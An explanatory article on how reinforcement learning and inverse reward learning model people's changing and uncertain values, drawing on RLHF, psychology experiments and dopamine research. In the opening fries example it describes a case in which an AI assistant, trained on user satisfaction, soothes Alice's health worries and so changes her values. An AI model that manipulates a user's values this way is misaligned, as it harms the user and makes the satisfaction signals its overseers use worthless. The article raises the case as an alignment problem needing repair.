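# Modelling Changing and Uncertain Human Values with Reinforcement Learning

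## What does it mean to describe a person's values with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a part of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers developed the method for games, robots and control systems, where somebody can write down what counts as success. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, use the same mathematics to describe people. They treat the person as the agent and represent what the person wants with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour.

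The description is easiest to apply to someone whose wants are fixed, but most people's wants change as they learn, get hungry, grow older and make new friends. People are also often unsure what they want to begin with. A machine that serves such a person has to work out what she wants from what she says and does, while her wants and her behaviour are both changing. The machine's own actions may cause some of these changes.

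### Alice and the fries

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health issues. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food, such as fries, so the assistant has conflicting instructions from the same person.

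What the assistant should do depends a good deal on why she is asking. There are at least five explanations.

- She learned something. New blood tests show that fried food was never the trouble. She cares about the same things as before, but her old instruction no longer serves them. The assistant should order the fries and correct its picture of her diet.
- She was hungry or tempted. It is eleven at night and she will regret it by morning. This is exactly the request she wanted the assistant to refuse, so there is a good case for refusing, or at least for reminding her and waiting ten minutes.
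- She made a mistake. She tapped the wrong line on the menu, or believed that this restaurant bakes its fries. The assistant should check with her.
- Her values changed. She has thought it over and would now give up some health for meals she enjoys. An assistant that keeps refusing holds her to wishes she has dropped.
- The assistant changed her values. Carroll and colleagues describe this case too. Training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. Alice is now content, but her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant served her well, since the assistant produced it. The training needs repair, and what to do about tonight's fries is unclear.

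People consider explanations like these all the time when they watch each other. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed volunteers the path of a simulated diner, also called Alice, who heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. The 31 volunteers given no other information mostly wrote that she did not know about a nearer donut store, that she preferred this one, or that she gave in to temptation. Other volunteers, who had first seen two episodes in which she favoured the cafe, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for the same walk.

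### Alice's meals as a decision process

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the situations Alice can be in, such as rested or sluggish, at home or out with friends. The actions are what she can do, here order salad or fries. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "salad on weekdays, anything on Saturday".

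Suppose, with invented numbers, that fries are a treat tonight but leave Alice sluggish, so that she enjoys the next two days less.

| Tonight's order | Reward tonight | Tomorrow | The day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fries | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Salad | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

The total is the return, the sum of rewards over time. How far ahead Alice looks decides which order wins. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts. With a horizon of two days fries win by 14 to 13, and with a horizon of three days salad wins by 20 to 18. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, does similar work more smoothly by shrinking each later reward:

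return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Fries score higher than salad at γ = 0.5 (13 to 11.25), but salad scores higher at γ = 0.9 (18.0 to 16.8). Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1. The reward function is the same in each case, so Alice could switch from salad to fries without any change in her rewards, only because she is looking less far ahead.

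A value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action. This use of "value" is unrelated to a person's values in the ordinary sense. If Alice's policy is to order salad tonight, the value of her evening, counted over three days, is 20.

### What the assistant cannot see

An MDP takes for granted that the decision-maker knows the present state. The assistant does not. It has Alice's orders, the time of day and whatever she types, while her blood tests, her hunger and above all what she cares about stay hidden. Researchers call this partial observability. The remedy is for the assistant to hold a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden possibility, and to revise it after each observation. The revised probability of a possibility s after an observation o is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance of seeing o if s were true:

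p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

Alice is in a similar position. She may be wrong about the menu, and she may not know how much she will mind feeling sluggish.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a hidden reward function from someone's behaviour. Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They preferred this to copying the behaviour because, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the reward function describes a task more succinctly than the policy does and carries over better to new settings. For example, if the restaurant where Alice orders lentil salad closes, an assistant that has only copied her order has no basis for choosing another meal, but one that has learned roughly how she weighs taste against health can choose from a different menu.

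"Optimal" is too strong for people, so inference needs a rule for how reward turns into imperfect choice. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability of choosing c, U(c) is the worth of that choice (for Alice, the return), and E is the average over chance. The parameter β sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 Alice chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. With the totals of 20 and 18 from the table, she orders fries on about 12% of evenings at β = 1, and on about one evening in 400 at β = 3. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification. If all one knows is that a person does acceptably well on average, the Boltzmann rule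 describes her choices while adding no further assumptions about them.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Alice still has the preferences in the table, and gives a 20% chance that they have reversed, with 20 for fries and 18 for salad. She would order fries 12% of the time if her preferences were unchanged and 88% of the time if they had reversed. A single order of fries then raises the probability of a reversal from 20% to 65%. Now suppose the assistant also considers that Alice might have the same aims but be tempted, in which case she would order fries 88% of the time on nights like this one. It starts with 50% on unchanged preferences without temptation, 30% on temptation and 20% on a reversal. With temptation included as a possible explanation, the same order raises the probability of a reversal only to 35%, and raises that of temptation to 53%.

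Many systems have no such list. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the rule omits β, which is the same as setting it to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the standard approach as a single fixed β for how noisy a person's choices are overall. This treats every departure from the best option as the same kind of random error. Evans and colleagues object that people depart from the best option in systematic ways. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

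Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward inference to language models, the programs behind chatbots. It is now one of several methods that developers use after a model's initial training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements, typically about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model that can score any answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The second step uses the Boltzmann rule to link the difference between two answers' scores to the chance that a person prefers one over the other. The reward model learns from a fixed dataset and, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out, then stays constant while the language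 model trains against it.

### Behaviour, preference, values and reward function

Alice's behaviour is what she did, which was to order fries. Her preference is her ranking of the options at that time. The word "preference" is itself ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that it is used for a disposition to choose something, for liking it more, and for judging it better all things considered. For example, at eleven at night Alice may choose the fries, enjoy them less than she would have enjoyed the salad, and think throughout that she should have kept to her plan.

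Her values are what she cares about across many evenings like this one, such as her health, good food, and running her own life. They give her reasons for ranking one option above another, but the ranking doesn't include those reasons. The reward function represents her values mathematically, as the 10 and the 6 in the table.

The literature often conflates values with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Their sampling made these results more likely, because they chose papers that cite four influential works, most of them on RLHF. Still, the sampled papers are among the most cited in the field. Lambert also complains that "value" means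 an estimate of future reward in one paragraph and a moral principle in the next, and that authors do not always mark the difference.

Nobody has looked inside Alice and found a 10. A robot's reward function exists because an engineer wrote it, whereas Alice's exists because an observer chose to describe her that way. Decision theory does give some licence for this. If a person's rankings satisfy certain axioms of consistency, there is a utility function that reproduces them, and she chooses as if she were maximising it. That does not establish that anything in her computes it. Nor need the function be unique, since, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, stress, several different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. (Neuroscientists also use "reward" for a signal in the brain. That is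 a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

The usual reward function also fits some wants badly. It scores one step at a time, but Alice's first request covered a whole stretch of time, including what should happen if she later asked for the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that step-by-step rewards cannot easily express a wish such as keeping a promise unless the state records the relevant history. Here the state would have to record that Alice once asked for refusals. Scoring outcomes with a single number also assumes that she can always trade health against pleasure at some rate. But people sometimes cannot say which of two options is better, and do not find them equally good either.

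Reward functions can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people weigh cost against quality fairly easily, and they note that the format is compact. A reward function should be judged by whether it predicts and guides behaviour well enough for the task. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) take a similarly limited view in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, where they treat reward models as targets for optimisation and decline to call them accurate representations of human values.

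### The static-preference assumption

Most methods also simplify by assuming that a person's reward function never changes, which Carroll and colleagues call the static-preference assumption. Under this assumption, eating fries in the same circumstances gives Alice the same reward in March and in October.

Assuming that a person has a single, fixed reward function is attractive because it defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return. The assistant can pool all of Alice's past choices as evidence about that function, and developers can learn it once and optimise it afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when a system deals with someone over a short period and the wider social setting matters little. Smart and colleagues judged that 53% of the papers they reviewed treated values as static, but that figure is rough because their annotators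 agreed on the question only 51% of the time. More recently, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) starts from the premise that values are neither fixed nor universal.

A fixed reward function can account for more than one might expect. If Alice gets new blood tests, her beliefs change; if she is hungry, she is in a different state; and if she taps the wrong line, the Boltzmann rule treats that as noise. But a fixed function cannot represent a change in what she cares about, whether she or the assistant caused it. Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward function vary with the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates an outcome at a given time. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP. They accept that one could instead keep a single function and include θ in the state, but reply that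 this does not settle whether to judge the fries by the standards of the Alice who asked for refusals or of the Alice who is ordering.

A model that assumes values are fixed treats a real change in values as error. Say Alice orders salad 300 times, changes her mind, and then orders fries 30 times. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 and one fixed reward function fits a reward gap of 2.3 in favour of salad, because she ordered salad 10 times as often and e^2.3 is about 10. It treats the fries as mistakes and ignores the fact that they all came last. But if Alice ordered fries only because she was having a bad month, an assistant that learned only from her latest orders would mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise warns that alignment to a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent longer-term commitments.

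## Why do people's values change, and why are they uncertain?

If Alice orders fries every night for a month, her assistant needs some model of what changes people's wants before it can tell whether her values have changed or she is just having a bad month. Psychologists and economists have studied several causes. Hunger alters a person's preferences for an hour or two, while a poor childhood or a few years among new people may alter what she cares about for decades.

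### Hunger

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. Each employee chose a snack a week ahead and could choose again when the snacks arrived. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Both the first choice and the delivery took place either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, which made four groups of 50.

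| Hungry when choosing ahead? | Hungry when the snack came? | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Took unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 26% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 92% |

The people in the top two rows were all choosing food for a time just after lunch, but those who were hungry while choosing picked junk food much more often than those who were not (44% against 26%). Ordering something heavier makes sense for a time when you expect to be hungry, but they were projecting their present appetite onto a time when they would not be.

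Hunger does not explain the figures in the last column. People who were full on both occasions could predict their later appetite from their current one, yet most of those who had picked fruit still switched. Across the four groups, between 62% and 82% of those who had chosen fruit changed to junk food, and at most 8% went the other way. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. So Alice could be sincere both when she asks after lunch to be refused fries and when she orders them at eleven.

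Hunger seems to affect a fairly narrow range of choices. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people twice, each time after an overnight fast, and gave them a protein shake before one of the tests. Hunger raised the odds of choosing the tastier food over the healthier one by about 22%, which was only just statistically significant. It had no significant effect on whether people would wait for a larger book voucher or give money to a charity. Hungry participants also looked longer at the tasty food, and this accounted for roughly 30% of the effect on their food choices. Other studies of hunger and choice have conflicting results, as *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* notes. A model of Alice can account for these effects by including hunger in her state, without changing her values.

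### Age, generation and company

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about how they change over ten years. In one study, some participants rated how much various values mattered to them now and ten years earlier, while others predicted how much those values would matter to them in ten years. Younger people reported more change than older people, but at every age, people remembered more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the next one.

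Some of the changes people remember in their values may not have happened. Read and van Leeuwen cite research in which people reconstruct their past attitudes from their beliefs about how people change. For example, those who think age makes people conservative remember having been more liberal than they were.

Another problem with comparing the young and the old is that they grew up in different times. In *The Silent Revolution*, Inglehart (1977) used surveys from 1970 in which people in six West European countries picked the two most important of four national goals. He called people materialists if they picked keeping order and fighting rising prices, and postmaterialists if they picked free speech and more say in government. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among those under 25.

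Inglehart argued that people keep the priorities they form in youth, and that the older group was more materialist because it had grown up with war and scarcity. If being young made people postmaterialist, they should have become materialist as they aged. Later surveys of the same birth cohorts showed no general shift of this kind, although inflation temporarily made people more materialist. However, researchers can't assign childhoods at random, and the younger cohorts also had more schooling, which may explain part of the difference.

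In *Personality and Social Change*, Newcomb (1943) studied how the people around them influenced students at Bennington, a Vermont college with liberal teachers and students from mostly conservative, well-off families. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of students in their last two years. About 25 years later, Newcomb and others found that the graduates were still more liberal than comparable women. The women had chosen the college, so they may already have been open to changing their politics, but a wish to fit in on campus is unlikely to explain, alone, a difference that lasted 25 years.

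### Does choosing change what people like?

People may also come to like something because they chose it. Brehm introduced the standard test, the free-choice experiment, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Psychologists interpreted this as a change of preference and usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, meaning that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something with good points and relieve the discomfort by thinking less of it.

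Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a person who rates two items the same may still like one more. She will tend to choose that one and to rate it higher the next time, even if choosing it had no effect on her.

Their simplest illustration comes from an experiment in which children and monkeys chose between two items, A and B, and then between the rejected item and a third, C. The experimenters assumed that subjects with stable preferences would choose C half the time. But suppose all six rankings of the three items are equally likely. A child who picks A over B must rank them ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those three. So children whose preferences never change will reject B again two-thirds of the time.

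Chen and Risen then tested the objection on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places between rankings. The other half chose after the second ranking, but their chosen and rejected prints had also moved apart, by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not significant. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem Chen and Risen offered in support is incorrect as stated, but the movement observed in the second group does not depend on the theorem.

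Researchers have since run many experiments that control for this artefact, and most of the evidence points to a real but smaller effect. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four of them and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the field. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

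Experimenters can remove the artefact by controlling what people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had preferred the face they had in fact rejected. When they saw the same pairs again, they picked their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap and 57% of the time if there had. This is a large effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of believing they had chosen the face from the effect of arguing for it.

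The effect disappeared in an experiment with money. In *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), people chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or clearly worse. Which alternative they saw was random, so chance determined whether they took the target. They then made eight choices, each between one of these targets and a new lottery. People who had taken the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The main analysis included 586 people, enough to detect a fairly small effect.

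A likely reason for the difference is that a lottery states its odds and prizes in full, whereas people have to work out how much they like a face. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which choices changed preferences mostly when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) suggests a mechanism consistent with this finding. Suppose someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally, mostly on taste. When she has to choose between them, she thinks about health to break the tie and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, so she gives the orange a higher score. If this is right, choosing changes preferences partly by making people consider something they had left out.

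### Who is uncertain, and about what?

Chen and Risen's objection is about the experimenters' uncertainty. The students may have known which print they liked, but a ranking measured their preferences only roughly. An assistant is in the experimenters' position when Alice knows what she wants but the assistant doesn't. More observations should help it infer her preference, because she already has one.

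Alice herself may also be unsure of her values because she has not had the relevant experience. Read and van Leeuwen mention people who had never held a hand in ice water and greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot predict what some experiences will be like for them. Her main example is having a first child. She thinks people cannot learn what being a parent is like for them in any other way, and having the child may also change what they care about. Decision theory requires a value for each outcome, but someone without children has no first-hand basis for assigning one to being a parent.

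Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can learn little about how parenthood would be for her by asking parents or looking up how satisfied they are on average, and that deciding by survey alone would mean setting aside her own view of her life. Paul suggests she choose instead by whether she wants to find out what the new life is like. *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (Pettigrew, 2015) argues that ordinary decision theory can handle this choice, because a person can treat the value of parenthood to her as unknown and assign probabilities to the possibilities. This seems mathematically right, but she has to get the probabilities from somewhere, and most of her evidence is other people's testimony. The approach also leaves open whether the decision should rest on the values she has before the child or after it.

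In other cases there may be no settled preference for anyone to discover. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

People often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The psychologists proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*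 (1979), but they got the same reversals using real payments.

Slovic (1995) concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that the form of the question affects the preference. If so, the question of which bet someone really prefers may have no answer, and asking it repeatedly would mainly show how they respond to being asked. An assistant that offers Alice a menu would then be helping to create the preference it records.

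Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as built from a person's reasons and values, so Alice could still care steadily about her health even if she has no standing preference between soup and salad. Some preferences are also very firm. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment, participants chose the plainly better of two lotteries about 95% of the time.

### Could tastes be stable after all?

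Some economists would explain most of these changes without saying that people's tastes changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They explained changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and the skills that past consumption leaves behind. For example, someone who listens to a lot of classical music learns to hear more in it, so she enjoys each hour of listening more. Stigler and Becker treat this as a fall in the price of enjoyment, which leads her to listen more even though her underlying taste is the same. They preferred this account partly because people can explain any behaviour afterwards by saying that tastes changed, even if they could not have predicted it.

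Becker and Murphy (1988) applied the idea to drugs and cigarettes in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A smoker's utility in each period depends on how much she smokes now, c, and on a stock of past smoking, S:

utility = u(cₜ, Sₜ), with Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Sₜ + cₜ

Here d is the rate at which the effects of past smoking wear off. A larger stock makes her worse off overall but makes the next cigarette worth more to her. The function u never changes, so in reinforcement learning terms this is a fixed reward function with her history in the state.

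If the model is right, smokers who know that a tax will rise next year should cut down now, because smoking today will strengthen their craving when cigarettes are more expensive. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) found evidence of such foresight in cigarette sales across US states. But *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the same kind of test to Canadian data, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. This is a good reason to distrust the test when researchers run it on total sales.

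Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets, schools and workplaces shape what people care about, as well as setting the prices and rules they face. People pick up these values largely through upbringing and imitation, without deciding to, and may keep them after the circumstances that shaped them are gone.

If Bowles is right, restoring the old prices should not always restore the old behaviour. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have stopped seeing punctuality as an obligation and begun to see the extra care as a service they could buy. Or they may have learned from the small fine that lateness was not serious, which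 Stigler and Becker would count as a change in knowledge.

Stable tastes can explain some of Inglehart's survey results. People who put prices and order first because they are short of money and safety may have the same tastes as everyone else but less to spend. People who keep those priorities through decades of prosperity are harder to explain this way. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found similar persistence in Germany. Years after reunification had put all Germans under the same laws, people from the former East still wanted the state to provide more than people from the West did, even after allowing for income. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

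Someone who holds that tastes are stable could still add a stock of "experience with the state" to the utility function. With enough hidden stocks, a fixed function can reproduce any sequence of choices, so choices alone can refute only specific versions of the theory, in which the stock and the rates at which it builds up and wears off are specified. The most useful evidence would come from experiments in which researchers give a randomly chosen group a new experience, then restore the old prices and information and check who returns to their old choices. For example, if Alice orders fries only because new blood tests showed that she could safely eat them, she should return to salad when she learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples. If she has come to care more about enjoying her meals than about living a few extra years, the same news may not change her order.

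## Can reward learning in the brain explain how values change?

Suppose the laboratory corrects its mistake, and Alice learns that fried food is bad for her after all. She might go back to salad that evening, or she might keep ordering fries for weeks. Which she does depends partly on how her brain learned to want fries. Neuroscientists and economists have several models of this learning, which differ on how fast a want can change and what has to happen before it does.

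### Learning from prediction errors

The simplest model keeps an estimate, V, of how rewarding something is and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received, and r − V is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the reward was than expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that each update corrects. Say Alice tries a new snack with a reward of 1, starting from V = 0 with α = 0.1. Her estimate rises to 0.1 after the first snack, 0.19 after the second and 0.65 after the tenth. If the recipe then changes and the next ten snacks give her no reward, it falls to 0.23. V is therefore an average that gives recent experiences the most weight, so a short run of recent rewards can outweigh a longer run of earlier ones.

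The best-known evidence comes from cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described recordings from monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. To explain why the response moves to the signal, the model needs an error that also counts what comes next:

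error = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

An unexpected signal brings no juice, but it raises the value of the monkey's situation and so produces a positive error.

Recordings alone can't establish that dopamine causes learning. Schultz summarises later experiments in which researchers used light to control dopamine cells directly. Rodents worked to switch these cells on and avoided a chamber where researchers suppressed the cells' activity. Monkeys came to prefer whichever option brought stimulation.

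Neuroscientists still disagree about what the dopamine signal encodes. Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, so that an animal works backwards from a reward to what came before it. Namboodiri explains his doubts about the classic account in a 2024 interview with The Transmitter. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) discusses a different complication: prediction errors also seem to help animals learn things other than value, such as which of two equally good flavours is coming. Neither objection overturns the stimulation results, in which activating dopamine cells made animals pursue things they had no other reason to pursue.

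### Habits and plans

Under the update rule, Alice's estimate for fries falls only if she orders them and finds them disappointing. But people can also reason about consequences. Someone who plans remembers what each action leads to and works out afresh what that is worth to her now:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome × its present worth)

Suppose Alice's stored values are 10 for ordering fries and 6 for ordering salad. Then she gets a stomach bug after eating fries at a friend's house, and the thought of them revolts her, so eating them would now be worth −5. If she plans, she values the order at −5 straight away and chooses salad. If she acts from habit, with α = 0.1, the stored value falls to 8.5 after one unpleasant order, 7.2 after two and 5.9 after three, so she eats three more portions of fries before she switches to salad. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*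 gives the general reason for this lag. A habit-like policy compresses the results of much past learning about one reward function, so it can't adjust at once when the reward function changes.

Psychologists separate habits from plans with the devaluation test. Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by following them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, no pellets came, so they could not learn from new outcomes. Compared with rats that still liked the pellets, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much.

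The evidence in people is weaker. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found that people who had practised pressing a button for a snack over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of it, but de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which extra training failed to create habits. Habits that people already have may be easier to detect. Neal and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, though they said they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same cinema habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

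Values can also fall without the reward being experienced again. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscience research reveals unexpected role of dopamine in reshaping reward memories*, reports that dopamine helps lower the value of a remembered reward. A theory that ties learning to each new reward does not predict this.

### Rewards that depend on the body

Neither model explains why r should be high or low to begin with. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning, published in 2014, derives it from the body's needs. Suppose the body has a target for stored energy, and let d be the shortfall. The theory defines a drive that grows with the shortfall, and defines reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. With a single need, a simple version is

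reward = d² before − d² after

Now suppose that a meal supplies 4 units of energy.

| Alice before the meal | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry | 8 | 4 | 64 − 16 = 48 |
| A little hungry | 4 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Full | 0 | −4 (too much) | 0 − 16 = −16 |

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if the animal discounts the future, collecting the most reward under this definition is the same as keeping the body as close as possible to its targets over time. The theory therefore offers a reason why brains that seek reward would evolve.

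Salt-deprived rats are good evidence for something of this kind. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats disliked a very salty taste until researchers deprived them of salt. The rats then wanted it before they had tasted it in their new condition. Every earlier experience of the taste had been unpleasant, so rats relying on a stored average of those experiences would have avoided it.

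*Reward bases* proposes that the brain gets this flexibility without planning, by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and weighting these values by current need. If fries score 8 for food and 0 for water, and soup scores 3 and 6, then someone with a weight of 1 on food and 0.2 on water values fries at 8 and soup at 4.2. If the weights are swapped, soup is worth 6.6 and fries 1.6, without any new learning. There must be many such scores. Rolls (2025), in *Reward-specific satiety and motivation*, notes that eating chicken until one is full makes chicken less appealing but leaves bananas attractive, so a single number for hunger is not enough.

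The presence of another animal can also change the weights. ScienceBlog's *When needs compete, love trumps thirst* describes work by Goldberg and colleagues on male birds that had learned that a flashing light meant they could drink. When a bird was alone, the light produced a large dopamine signal and he went for the water. When a female was in the cage, he ignored the light and the dopamine signal stopped.

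Researchers disagree about when the brain registers that food has met a need. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate the food's benefit, which would explain why food delivered straight to the stomach is less rewarding. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) instead attributes the lasting effect of food to signals that arise after it leaves the mouth, and treats earlier signals as proxies that help with learning.

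### Judging options against their neighbours

People also learn how good something is compared with what was available alongside it. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) found signs of this in experiments on gains and losses, and Bavard and colleagues (2018) extended the model to differences in scale. One version rescales each reward to the range of its context before learning from it:

scaled reward = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

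In *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri had people learn about pairs of options by trial and error. The options in some pairs gave either 10 points or nothing, and those in other pairs gave either 1 point or nothing.

| Option | Chance of winning | Average points | Average scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the 10-point pair | 75% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse of the 10-point pair | 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
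| Better of the 1-point pair | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse of the 1-point pair | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experimenters then mixed the pairs. When participants had to choose between the worse 10-point option and the better 1-point option, they tended to choose the 1-point option, which pays less than a third as much. In the same way, Alice could come to prefer the best dish at a bad canteen to the worst dish at a good restaurant, even if the restaurant's dish is much nicer. Participants made more of these mistakes when the original learning was easier. The rescaling theory predicts this, because people who learn a context better also adapt to it more.

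Molinaro and Collins (2023) suggest another explanation, that participants may have set themselves the goal of picking the winner in each pair and felt rewarded whenever they succeeded, regardless of the points. If so, the result is more a sign that people create their own rewards than an error in measuring reward.

### Present bias

Preferences can also reverse when nobody learns anything, simply because a date gets closer. Economists model this by multiplying every reward that isn't immediate by an extra factor β below 1. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the Boltzmann rule.) Leaving out ordinary discounting,

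worth now = reward today + β × (sum of later rewards)

Suppose β = 0.6 and Alice can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Both rewards are in the future, so both are multiplied by β. She compares 6 with 9 and decides to wait. A day later she compares 10 now with 9 for waiting, and takes the 10. An ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay, however far off the reward is.

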